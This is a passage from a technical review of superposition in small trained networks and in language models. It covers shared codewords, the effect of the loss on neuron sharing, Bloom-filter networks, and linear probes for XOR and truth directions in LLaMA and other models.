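Kong and colleagues report that the emergence of codes in the earlier experiments was tightly correlated with improvements in accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit followed the process in more detail, mostly in networks with 16 or 32 neurons and formulas of 8 or 16 ANDs of four inputs. They placed a linear layer that mixes the inputs in front of the network, so the codes are visible only in the product of that layer's weight matrix and the neurons' weight matrix. The mixing layer has as many outputs as inputs, so the next layer can generally undo it exactly,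 and the inputs are not in superposition.

For each neuron and each AND, Bebchuk and Shavit count how many of the four weights would have to change for the group to match a code. Many codes in the trained network grew from positions that were already close to a code at random initialisation. Other positions that started close lost their pattern during training, disproportionately on neurons that already carried codes for several other ANDs.

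Starting close to a code is not very surprising, because most random positions do. Counting signs alone, 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns are within one flip of the all-positive code, and 11 are within one flip of the code with one positive and three negative weights. (Bebchuk and Shavit can also require the weights to exceed a margin, which makes matches rarer.) The rejections are more interesting because they depend on what else the neuron carries. If codes formed independently, a promising position would do as well on a crowded neuron as on an empty one. Promising positions do worse on crowded neurons, which indicates that training spreads the ANDs out to limit interference, as we would expect if the network uses codewords.

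Their main subject is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that trains to similar accuracy from its original starting weights. In one representative run, the trained network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Keeping only the largest quarter of the weights between the mixing layer and the neurons lowered this to 0.725 and destroyed some of the codes. Resetting the remaining weights to their initial values gave 0.856 before any retraining, because removing the other weights had created many codes. Retraining these weights raised the accuracy to 0.963. The retrained network had similar accuracy to the original but different codes. In one case, a code had moved from a neuron that would have carried four codes to one with fewer.

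This is some support for grade 3, the learned mechanism. Bebchuk and Shavit use the distance to a code, and its change early in training, to predict which weights belong to the surviving subnetwork, and their method often does better than standard ones based on weight size. So the codes predict something beyond the pattern that defined them, but this result doesn't show whether they also predict which inputs the network gets wrong. A stricter test would use the overlaps in the trained weights to list the inputs that should cause false alarms, as x₁, x₃ and x₅ do in the example above, and check whether the network fails on them.

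### What a single output leaves open

In the pairwise-AND task, each AND has its own output and its own row of readout weights. A formula network has only one row, which adds up evidence from all the codewords, and the loss doesn't reward the network for keeping the ANDs distinguishable. The network's accuracy therefore measures how well it computes a single function, the OR of the ANDs.

That function is easy to approximate without computing any ANDs. If each input is on with probability one half, the formula with eight ANDs of four inputs is false 60 percent of the time, so always answering "false" is 60 percent accurate. Answering "true" whenever at least 18 of the 32 inputs are on raises the accuracy to about 71 percent, because a complete AND is more likely when more inputs are on. Kong and colleagues modify the random inputs, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 78.7 percent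 of their unsplit network. But it suggests that accuracies in that range are weak evidence of whether the network computes the individual ANDs. An accuracy of 99.4 percent is much harder to explain by counting active inputs.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit also trained networks with two to four outputs, each with its own formula. Such a network must keep the formulas separate, but it may still merge the ANDs within each formula. A single output cannot show whether the network represents each AND separately. Fitting a linear probe for each AND to the hidden activations, and comparing it with a probe on a network with random weights, would measure this directly.

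### The name-pair task

The athlete-name task described earlier has the same structure, since it requires an OR of eight ANDs, each joining a first name and a last name. The 2026 forum post that introduced the task also reports the results of training a six-neuron network on it.

The trained network used two methods at once. A couple of neurons voted for the famous pairs, much as in the hand-built network with shared codewords. Others worked in pairs and voted against combinations that did not match, using the scores that cancel for a true pair. With example scores, the cancelling method works like this:

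| Input | Sum of scores | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe (+1) Ruth (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton (+2) Manning (−2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton (+2) Ruth (−1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Babe (+1) Manning (−2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The output here is 0.5 − ReLU(sum) − ReLU(−sum), which is positive only if the scores cancel. This method needs two neurons. Swapping the last names of two athletes turns a sum of 1 into −1, as in the last two rows, while the true pairs have a sum of 0. A single ReLU neuron's output can only rise or only fall as the sum grows, so no threshold on it can separate 0 from both 1 and −1.

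Every famous pair produces the same activations, zero in both neurons, so the layer has no codewords for individual athletes that could overlap. The layer therefore doesn't show superposition of athletes, even though one could claim that its two neurons "store a thousand facts" because adding athletes requires only new scores.

Cancelling also solves the small example with four neurons. If exactly two of the twelve inputs are on at a time, the two inputs of each AND can be given opposite scores, from +1 and −1 for the first AND to +6 and −6 for the sixth. Two neurons can then decide whether the formula is true, without the four overlapping codewords. A network's accuracy on such a formula therefore does not show which solution it uses.

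### When cancelling can replace sharing

Cancelling works for names because every input contains exactly one first name and one last name. It fails with arbitrary boolean inputs because when all inputs are off, the sum is zero and the network outputs a match.

A short counting argument shows how much the input restriction matters. Take n ANDs of the form xᵢ AND yᵢ. Each neuron's sum consists of a part from the x inputs and a part from the y inputs. Consider two settings of the x inputs that differ at xᵢ. If yᵢ is the only y input on, the formula is true for one setting and false for the other, so the x parts must differ on at least one neuron. Suppose that each neuron's x part can take at most 2ᵇ distinguishable values. Then d neurons can tell apart at most 2ᵈᵇ settings. If every combination of x inputs can occur, there are 2ⁿ of them, and

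d · b ≥ n.

If exactly one x input is on, as with first names, there are only n settings, so the requirement shrinks to d · b ≥ log₂ n.

For n = 64 and b = 8, arbitrary inputs need at least eight neurons, while names need only 6 bits, less than the x part of a single neuron can carry. Sparse inputs lie in between, because the number of possible settings grows with the number of inputs that can be on together. For formulas on unrestricted inputs, the cancelling solution therefore cannot replace a whole layer unless the weights are extremely precise. The bound only requires the layer as a whole to retain enough information about the inputs to compute the formula, so it does not show that each AND can be read separately.

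The cancelling solution needs precise parameters in practice too. In the name-pair experiment, random noise was added to all the learned parameters of a two-neuron network, in proportion to their size, and noise of about 10 percent was enough to lower its accuracy. This fits the spacing of the scores. If eight athletes have scores from 1 to 8, 10 percent of the largest score is 0.8, nearly the gap of 1 between neighbouring athletes. With a thousand athletes, the same relative noise would scramble most of the pairs. In the experiment, further training restored the perfect solution after noise of about 10 percent, but recovery became harder as the noise increased.

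Training does not always find the cancelling solution either. It did so reliably with two neurons when the network used a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of negative values through, and the scores started at negative values. Without that start, training needed strong changes in the learning rate or the noise from small batches to escape poor solutions. The paper suggests that shared codewords may be more common in larger networks, where later layers need to know which person the text names in order to retrieve other facts about them. The name-pair task does not require this, so it cannot test the suggestion.

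## What decides whether training finds a shared solution?

In the small networks trained so far, the sparsity of the inputs and the way the loss weighed a few large errors against many small ones mattered most. With squared error and a linear readout, training gave half of the functions a neuron each and ignored the rest. Raising the exponent of the loss was enough to make the same network share its neurons among all the functions. Networks whose readout feeds into a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU or a softmax, also learned to share neurons.

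### Sparser inputs

The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, the first trained example, computes

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

where x holds the 100 inputs and h the activations of the 40 neurons. Each input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The change from dedicated to shared neurons was gradual. At intermediate levels of sparsity, some neurons served several features while others still served one.

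They also worked out from the weights how a network with a little sharing handles interference. One neuron serves two features, a and b, with unequal weights. In their example, the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and the readout multiplies the result by 1/2 for |a| and by 2 for |b|. If only b is on, with a negative value, the neuron outputs |b|/2. The readout for b is then correct, and the readout for a is off by only |b|/4. If only a is on, with a positive value, the neuron outputs 2a. The readout for a is correct, but the readout for b is 4a when it should be 0.

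A second neuron, active when a is positive, cancels this large error by subtracting more than 4a from the output for b, which makes the total negative, so the output ReLU turns it into 0. (The second neuron must also do other work, because otherwise the two neurons could handle these two cases separately.) The subtraction does harm only when a and b are on together, because it then also removes some or all of the correct value for b. If each feature is on with probability p, this happens with probability about p², so the harm falls much faster than the benefit as the inputs become sparser.

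### Changing only the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim held the sparsity fixed and varied the loss. Their network has 50 neurons, no biases and a linear readout, and it must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input is on with probability 0.02, so on average two are on at a time. Under squared error, the network computed 50 outputs almost perfectly and ignored the other 50.

They measure how evenly a network spreads its errors by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the per-feature error divided by its mean. A network with no error on half the features and the same error on each of the others would score 1. The network trained with squared error scored 0.999. Networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 2 scored between 0.028 and 0.046, and these scores changed by at most 0.003 in repeated runs.

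They then analysed the network trained with exponent 4. Its input weights cluster around two values, 0.34 and −0.02. The neurons with large weights on a feature form its codeword. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

To test whether the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produces on its codeword to another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. Which neurons are active therefore determines which output is largest, and their exact activations matter little.

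Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: one value for all the weights on a codeword, one for all the other input weights, and a scale for the readout. The table compares the loss of this simplified network with that of several alternatives.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Three numbers, trained codewords | 1.13 |
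| Three numbers, designed codewords with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half of the features computed, a constant output for the others | about 26 |
| Half of the features computed, the others ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Random codewords come within a factor of two of the trained network, so it matters little which neurons carry which feature as long as the weights have this sparse, two-valued form. Building a nearly equivalent network from the description is strong evidence for a learned mechanism, the third grade of evidence. The variation in the weights on codewords remains partly unexplained. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation, but the best-fitting weights vary about as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

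The outputs are also too small. When a single input is on with a positive value v, the network returns about 0.81v. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, since shrinking every output also shrinks the leakage into outputs that should be zero.

An earlier version of this network had an advantage under squared error because its training target unintentionally mixed the inputs. The mixing came from a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, and a random embedding of the inputs. Together they changed the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a small matrix. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the learned neuron directions were concentrated in the subspace of M's 50 largest eigenvalues, which indicates that the neurons gained their advantage by fitting the mixing.

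### Why squared error is the borderline case

The variance-counting limit explains the squared-error result. The 100 target outputs are uncorrelated, so 50 neurons with a linear readout can reach a total R² of at most 50. Fifty dedicated neurons reach this limit, apart from a small constant that a network without biases can't easily add, so there was no much better solution for training to find. The mixing term in the earlier version made the outputs correlated, which raises the limit.

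*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a related bound on squared interference. When F features pass through d neurons to a linear readout, scaled so that each feature produces an output of 1 for itself, the squares of all the interference terms sum to at least F(F − d)/d. For 100 features and 50 neurons, this minimum is 100, or an average of 1 per feature.

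Suppose that a single input is on with value 1, and that the network returns g for it. The output then falls short by 1 − g, and the squared interference on the other 99 outputs adds up to at least g² on average. The total squared error is at least

(1 − g)² + g²,

which is smallest at g = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The dedicated solution makes no error on half of the features and an error of 1 on the other half, so its average is also 1/2. Sharing can at best tie with it, and in practice it does slightly worse, because inputs of opposite sign sometimes meet on the same neuron.

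With fourth powers, the tie disappears. If the interference is spread evenly over the 99 other outputs, its fourth powers add up to only g⁴/99, or about 3g⁴/99 if the values follow a bell curve. The smallest possible loss is then 37 to 89 times lower than that of the dedicated solution, and the best g is between 0.76 and 0.82. In the experiments, the loss was 28 times lower and the slope was 0.81. The calculation ignores the extra interference from inputs that are on together, so the smaller measured gain isn't surprising. It does explain the shrunken outputs without any fitted numbers. The same reasoning suggests that any exponent clearly above 2 should favour sharing, as the experiments found.

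The same calculation shows how much the output ReLU in Elhage and colleagues' networks can help under squared error. If half of the squared interference comes from negative values, which the ReLU removes, the total error for the same 100 features and 50 neurons becomes (1 − g)² + g²/2. Its minimum is 1/3, so sharing beats the dedicated solution. Shi and colleagues warn against concluding from these experiments that training needs different pressures for computing in superposition than for storing in superposition. The calculation supports their caution, since the storage models and the compressed ReLU network differ in output nonlinearity as well as task.

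### The same contrast in 400 networks

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks, varying the loss, the number of neurons (up to 400), the number of features per neuron and the sparsity. For each network, they compared the least interference that any linear readout could achieve with the bound above. This interference was 1.0002 times the bound with the fourth-power loss and between 18.6 and 32.3 times the bound with squared error. Such large ratios arise when some features have almost no share of the layer's activations, as when a network ignores them.

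Their second measure is the worst-case number of features that can be on at once before a linear rule with a threshold fails to read some feature. Under squared error, at least one feature was unreadable even when it was the only one on. Under the fourth-power loss, every feature stayed readable with up to 4 features on in the narrowest networks and up to 10 in the widest. Borobia and colleagues recorded a prediction of 10.79 for the underlying statistic before training the widest networks, and then measured 10.51. This difference between the losses held at all four widths, both feature loads and both sparsities.

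Random directions get as close to the bound as the trained network does, with ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005 in seven controls, so the trained ratio of 1.0002 does not show that training found a clever arrangement. The second measure does separate trained from untrained networks, but the trained networks' advantage over an untrained layer fell from a factor of 1.42 to 1.18 as width increased over the four widths. The fourth-power loss thus preserves the even spread of a random layer and improves on it somewhat, whereas squared error destroys it. Consistent with this, Newgas's frozen first layer came close to the trained one on pairwise ANDs.

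### A network that learned Bloom filters

Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error or its higher powers. Cross-entropy compares a predicted probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small network on a task closer to next-token prediction. Each input is a set of k tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary much larger than the number of dimensions of the token vectors. The network receives the sum of the k tokens' vectors, each scaled by a random positive weight, and must output a distribution that gives the k tokens equal probability and the others none. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, which for this task differs from cross-entropy only by a constant.

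The network has one hidden ReLU layer with a residual connection around it, followed by a softmax. After training, its input weights fell into two clearly separate ranges. They assign each token a sparse, random-looking codeword, and the layer's large negative output weights match this pattern exactly.

Gibson interprets the result as a Bloom filter, a data structure that represents a set by marking a few positions for each member. An item passes the membership test if all of its positions are marked. Members always pass, but a non-member can also pass if the members' positions happen to include all of its own.

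For example, suppose the input contains token A, with codeword {1, 2, 3} and weight 0.7, and token B, with codeword {3, 4, 5} and weight 1.2. Positions 1 to 5 hold 0.7, 0.7, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.2, and the others hold 0. The hidden layer pushes the positive values to nearly the same level, say 1, so only the union of the two codewords remains. The readout adds up the values at each token's positions, so A and B both score 3 despite their different weights. A token with codeword {1, 4, 6} scores 2, and the softmax gives it much less probability. A token with codeword {2, 4, 5} also scores 3, so the network wrongly includes it.

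The trained network failed in this way on a small share of inputs, where the probability on the correct tokens dropped clearly below its usual level. In the case Gibson examined in detail, the union completely covered the codeword of a token outside the set, and that token received about as much probability as the correct ones. Tokens whose codewords had one position outside the union received a little. Across a run of sampled sets, no token outside the set exceeded a chosen probability unless the union completely covered its codeword. The codewords therefore predict which inputs the network will get wrong, a kind of test that the formula networks in the previous section lacked.

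Gibson's network is nearly exact on most inputs and badly wrong on a few, while the errors of the hand-built networks of Hänni and colleagues are small on every sparse input. In a Bloom filter, the chance of a false positive falls exponentially as the codewords and the layer grow together, whereas interference in an ordinary linear readout falls only as a power of the width. Overlap between the codewords of tokens that appear together makes false positives less likely, because it makes the union of those codewords smaller.

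Gibson did not train the same network with squared error, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss. But there are two reasons to expect a softmax with cross-entropy to favour a shared solution. The softmax suppresses low scores, so small interference on the many absent tokens adds little to the loss. And a network that ignored half of the vocabulary would give those tokens almost no probability when they were correct, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

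Gibson acknowledges that the account of the mechanism is incomplete. It explains why false positives are rare but not why the probabilities of the correct tokens are as equal as they are. Gibson also says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who describe Gibson's work as concurrent with theirs, note that nearly the same things remain unexplained in the two networks. In both, the weights within a codeword vary, the readout deviates a little from a pseudoinverse, and the trained network outperforms the designed ones.

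### Extra weight on rare targets

The researchers who proposed the pairwise-AND task also had to deal with the rarity of true ANDs in their early training experiments. In an online discussion of their framework, they reported that training seemed to work best with a loss that used a higher power of the error and gave extra weight to outputs that should be 1. Once the true ANDs had enough weight, they added, lower exponents might train better. These impressions were preliminary, and the researchers had not yet decided how small an error should count as success.

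Newgas's networks support the second remark. They learned the dense circuit under squared error once the loss was reweighted, and reweighting lifts the variance-counting limit. So a higher exponent and a heavier weight on rare targets seem to partly substitute for each other.

### Which conditions resemble language-model training?

The table lists the trained networks by loss and output.

| Network | Loss | After the linear readout | Learned solution |
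|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values (Elhage and colleagues) | Squared error, weighted by importance | ReLU | Shared if inputs are sparse |
| 100 ReLUs (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim) | Squared error | Nothing | Dedicated, half of the functions ignored |
| 100 ReLUs (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim) | Exponents 2.5 to 8 | Nothing | Shared |
| All pairwise ANDs (Newgas) | Squared error, reweighted | Nothing | Shared by all neurons |
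| Sets of tokens (Gibson) | KL divergence | Softmax | Shared, sparse codewords |
| Table of random bits (*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*) | Cross-entropy | Softmax | Spread across all neurons |

Dedicated neurons appeared only in networks that combined unweighted squared error with a bare linear readout. Language models are instead trained with cross-entropy on the output of a softmax, like the last two networks in the table. This makes sharing more plausible in language models, but the networks in the table differ in much more than the loss. Most of the toy networks also have only one hidden layer, and the loss is computed directly on its output.

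In a language model, only the final layers are in that position. An MLP layer in the middle receives its training signal through all the layers above it, and nobody knows what effective loss this amounts to. Later neurons have their own thresholds, so they might discard small interference much as an output ReLU does. This would favour sharing, but it is only a conjecture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list two related questions as open. The first is whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers and bottlenecks, and the second is whether such networks learn the error-correcting layers that Hänni and colleagues use in their deep constructions.

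Weight decay is common in language-model training, and both Newgas and Gibson used it. It does not seem necessary for sharing, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report training with Adam and mention no weight decay. It also does not always produce dense codewords, since Gibson's were sparse after training with AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay. The rough calculation on pairwise ANDs suggested that weight decay favours the dense circuit there, so the effect may depend on the task.

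Language models also have to compute on inputs that are already in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this case by compressing their 100 inputs into 50 dimensions before the 50 neurons. The coefficient of variation rose to 0.20, still far below the 0.999 of the dedicated solution. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, it was 0.06. They did not check whether either network had learned codewords, so they treat these results only as indications of superposition.

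Sparsity may be the largest difference. The toy networks have two or three features on at once, and nobody knows the number for a language model. Borobia and colleagues examine dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small language model, that describe each activation with 64 active units. The dictionary's designers chose that number, so it is weak evidence of how many features the model has active, but it can serve as an example. In Newgas's dense circuit, the error grows like s²/d, where s is the number of active features and d is the number of neurons. With 64 features on, a layer would need about 455,000 neurons to match the error of 1,000 neurons with three features on. An MLP layer in Pythia-160m has about 3,000. If language models have that many features active at once, their layers probably cannot make every pairwise AND readable with a circuit like Newgas's. They could still share neurons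 among a smaller set of useful functions.

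## Can the XOR of two unrelated features be read from a language model?

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that linear probes could read several XORs of unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B almost without error. Two readers who tried other models had much less success, though their reports are brief and informal. The LLaMA-2-13B experiments covered only a handful of XORs in a space of 5,120 dimensions. They show that the model makes some unexpected functions readable, but not that it makes more functions readable than it has dimensions.

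### Why XOR is harder to read than AND

Suppose a model's activations contain two boolean features, a and b, along two different directions. Every input lands on one of four points in a plane: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The line a + b = 1.5 separates (1, 1) from the other three points, so a linear probe can read the AND. The line a + b = 0.5 separates (0, 0) from the other three, so a probe can also read the OR. Both probes work even if the model does nothing more than store a and b.

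As the first section showed, no line separates the two points where XOR is true from the two where it is false, because both pairs have the same midpoint. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe can therefore reach 75 percent accuracy on XOR without any XOR information, so only accuracy above that level is informative.

If the activations also contain a third direction for the XOR, the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any set of these corners from the rest, so a linear probe can read all 16 truth tables of two inputs, not just the 14 it can read without that direction.

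A formula makes this more precise. Code the features as A and B, each +1 or −1, so that the product AB is −1 exactly when the features differ. The average activation for any combination of the two can be written as

μ + A·t_a + B·t_b + AB·t_ab,

where the t's are vectors. If the network simply adds up its features, t_ab is zero and the XOR is unreadable. If the vector for a changes at all when b is on, t_ab is not zero. Whether a probe can then read the XOR depends on how long t_ab is compared with the noise in its direction. With bell-shaped noise, accuracy is 84 percent when t_ab is as long as one standard deviation of the noise, and 98 percent at two. So a small but consistent interaction between the features is enough.

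The claim that AND comes free also requires the activations to form tight clusters around the four points, as a commenter on the post pointed out. If a and b instead mean "x₁ is above 0.5" and "x₂ is above 0.5", with both numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line x₁ + x₂ = 4/3 still misclassifies one point in twelve.

### A dispute about unsupervised probes

The XOR claim came out of a discussion of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a direction for truth in a model's activations without labelled examples. CCS makes two versions of each question, with opposite answers appended. It groups the versions by answer and subtracts each group's average activation, to remove information about which answer was appended. It then looks for a probe whose outputs for the two versions are confident and opposite.

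A Google DeepMind team had shown that CCS can easily find a feature other than truth. When they added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the questions, CCS could learn the XOR of that word and the appended answer. This XOR always differs between the two versions of a question, so it satisfies CCS perfectly. Marks doubted that a linear probe could express it, because subtracting the averages should have removed the information about the answer.

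Rohin Shah, a member of the team, replied that the subtraction removes the direction for the answer but leaves the direction for the XOR. He suggested that models often have an XOR direction because it gives later layers access to every boolean function of the two features. CCS depends on such a direction when it works as intended. For example, when a movie review is followed by a claim about its sentiment, the truth of the claim is a kind of XOR of the review's sentiment and the appended answer. Shah did not claim that the same holds for arbitrary features, and he described his guess that the pattern recurs elsewhere as speculation.

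Marks thought even the narrower claim was wrong and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah. Marks then formulated the strongest version, that whenever a language model linearly represents a and b, it also represents their XOR, "even when there's no reason to do so". Here "linearly represents" means only that an accurate probe exists, which is grade 1 evidence. Marks would normally reserve the phrase for features that the model uses.

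### The experiment with cities

The experiment used about 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and the same number of negated versions. Half of the statements were true. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the others. This gives three features: has_alice, has_not (whether the statement contains "not") and label (whether the statement is true).

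| Name in front | Statement | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice XOR has_not | has_not XOR label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bob | The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alice | The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Alice | The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

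The probes were logistic regressions on the layer 14 residual stream at the final full stop of each statement. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Marks trained the probes on four fifths of the statements and tested them on the rest. In every case Marks checked, probes for the XORs had perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

Of the two XORs in the table, has_alice XOR has_not is the more surprising. The XOR of has_not and label is "yes" exactly when the named city is in the named country, however the sentence is phrased, so computing it would be useful to a model that has learned where cities are. The XOR of has_alice and has_not has no obvious use, which is why Marks put the most weight on it. A probe for this XOR scored at most 75 percent on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, so the high score in the trained model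 depends on what the model learned.

Shah objected that "not" may be a special case. Negation reverses the meaning of much of what it is combined with, so a model might routinely combine has_not with other features and use only some of the results. Marks partly addressed this objection with a variation that used random text from the model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Probes could still read the XOR of the two words. In a further variation, the name came at the end of the statement, and the probe read the activations over it.

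Marks also centred the activations for negated and affirmative statements separately, subtracting each group's own average. A probe could then no longer read has_not, but it could still read both XORs that involve it. In the formula above, centring removes B·t_b and leaves the XOR term untouched, as Shah had argued about CCS. If B is +1 for affirmative statements, the remaining features contribute A(t_a + t_ab) for affirmative statements and A(t_a − t_ab) for negated ones.

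The probe had about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so only the held-out scores count. About 600 statements were held out, enough to make near-perfect accuracy convincing. But they use the same template, the same two names and the same word "not" as the training statements, so the test covers new cities but not new ways of expressing the features.

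### Attempts to repeat the result

Some probes for label in the shuffled model scored well below 50 percent, probably because of how a small, balanced dataset was split into training and test sets. Suppose ten statements mention India and five are true. If all five true statements and three false ones land in the training set, the probe learns that "India" suggests a true statement. The two left for testing are both false, so it tends to get them wrong. This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain the high scores on the XORs.

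Marks then repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of text generated by LLaMA-13B, then either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". The three features were the likelihood of the first added token and the identities of the two words. Marks regarded the run mainly as a check that scores far below chance disappear with more data. Marks thought a proper test would need features that do not depend on single tokens and that a probe can clearly read. The probe could not clearly read the likelihood of the first added token.

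One commenter could not fully repeat the result with a different model and more varied text. They put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed an unreleased model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the single features scored above 90 percent, while probes for the XOR reached at most 75 percent, depending on the layer.

That is about what a probe would score with no XOR information. If a probe reads the name perfectly and the sentiment 90 percent of the time, the highest possible score without XOR information falls to about 70 percent, so the best layer may have contained a little XOR information. The commenter reported the result with low confidence. Another commenter probed Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and scored above 75 percent only at the last layer at step 16,000 of training.

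These reports leave several explanations open. The reviews vary far more than sentences built from one template, so the noise around each cluster is larger and a short t_ab is harder to detect. Sentiment also builds up over a whole review, whereas has_alice and has_not depend on single words. The models differ too. None of these tests compared simple and complex features in the same model, which would distinguish between these explanations.

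### Why do probes generalise at all?

Marks found the result puzzling because it seems to imply that linear probes should fail whenever the data change. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for a on data where b is always true. On these data, the XOR of a and b is always the opposite of a, so the probe can use either one equally well. When b becomes false, the XOR equals a instead. Marks showed that if a and the XOR are equally prominent, the probe learns an even mixture of the two and falls to 50 percent accuracy on the new data, whereas probes usually do better than that.

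The formula shows how much depends on "equally prominent". With b true, the two classes of a differ along t_a + t_ab, and a simple probe points in that direction. With b false, they differ along t_a − t_ab. The separation that remains on the new data is proportional to

|t_a|² − |t_ab|²,

where the bars denote length. If the vectors are equally long, this is zero. If t_ab is half as long as t_a and perpendicular to it, the probe keeps 60 percent of its separation. If t_ab is the longer one, the probe's ranking reverses.

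The puzzle then largely disappears, because reading the XOR depends on how t_ab compares with the noise, while transferring a probe for a depends on how t_a compares with t_ab. Suppose t_a is ten times as long as the noise and t_ab three times. A probe for the XOR is then 99.9 percent accurate, and a probe for a trained at one value of b keeps 83 percent of its separation at the other. Shah made the same argument in words, that a more prominent a can outweigh the XOR even in a mixed probe. Marks's visualisations also fit this explanation. When directions are ranked by how much the data varies along them, has_not comes first and has_alice third, while their XOR becomes visible only from the sixth onwards.

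Newgas reached a similar answer from the network trained on all pairwise ANDs. The network's readout can produce v₁ XOR v₂ as well as v₁, but the XOR needs much larger weights. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours v₁. The calculation above, applied to that circuit's class averages with the other inputs off, shows that a probe trained to detect v₁ while v₂ is off keeps about 87 percent of its separation when v₂ comes on. Its threshold would have to move, though, because turning v₂ on also raises the activity of many of the neurons that respond to v₁.

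It remains unclear why single features should be more prominent than their XORs, and Marks did not find any of the proposed answers fully convincing. XOR vectors also create a practical problem, because even a shorter one makes a probe somewhat sensitive to a feature that never varied in its training data. Shah regarded this as an ordinary spurious correlation, since when one feature is constant, the other is perfectly correlated with their XOR. Marks replied that experimenters can vary their data to remove a few known correlations, but not correlations with every boolean combination of features.

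### Truth and negation in later models

In Marks's own transfer tests, a probe for truth trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but a probe trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones. Later researchers have studied this failure in more models and in more detail.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) fits activations with a model of the same form as the formula above. A is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and B is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Two vectors describe how truth affects the activations. The general truth direction, t_G, is the same for affirmative and negated statements. The second direction, t_P, is multiplied by AB, so it points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. This makes t_P an XOR direction,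 although the paper does not call it that.

In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. On topics left out of the fitting, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, including the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, so it fails on negated ones.

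The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on. But on negated statements their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only in the middle layers.

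Their measurements fit the calculation above. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. The variance a direction explains is roughly the square of its length, so the remaining separation is about (0.1 − 0.38)/(0.1 + 0.38), or −58 percent, and the ranking should reverse. At layer 12, both directions explained about 0.33, so the score should be near chance. In the middle layers, t_G explained more of the variance than t_P, so a probe should transfer.

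Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes capture surface features such as whether a sentence is negated. The same vector can also be described as representing whether the city and the country match. As in the cities experiment, this match is the product of truth and negation, and the model could work it out before it takes account of "not". On this reading, the early layers hold the match, and the later layers compute its XOR with negation to get the truth of the whole sentence. The two directions then swap roles as the main feature and the XOR, so calling one of them "basic" makes sense only for a given layer.

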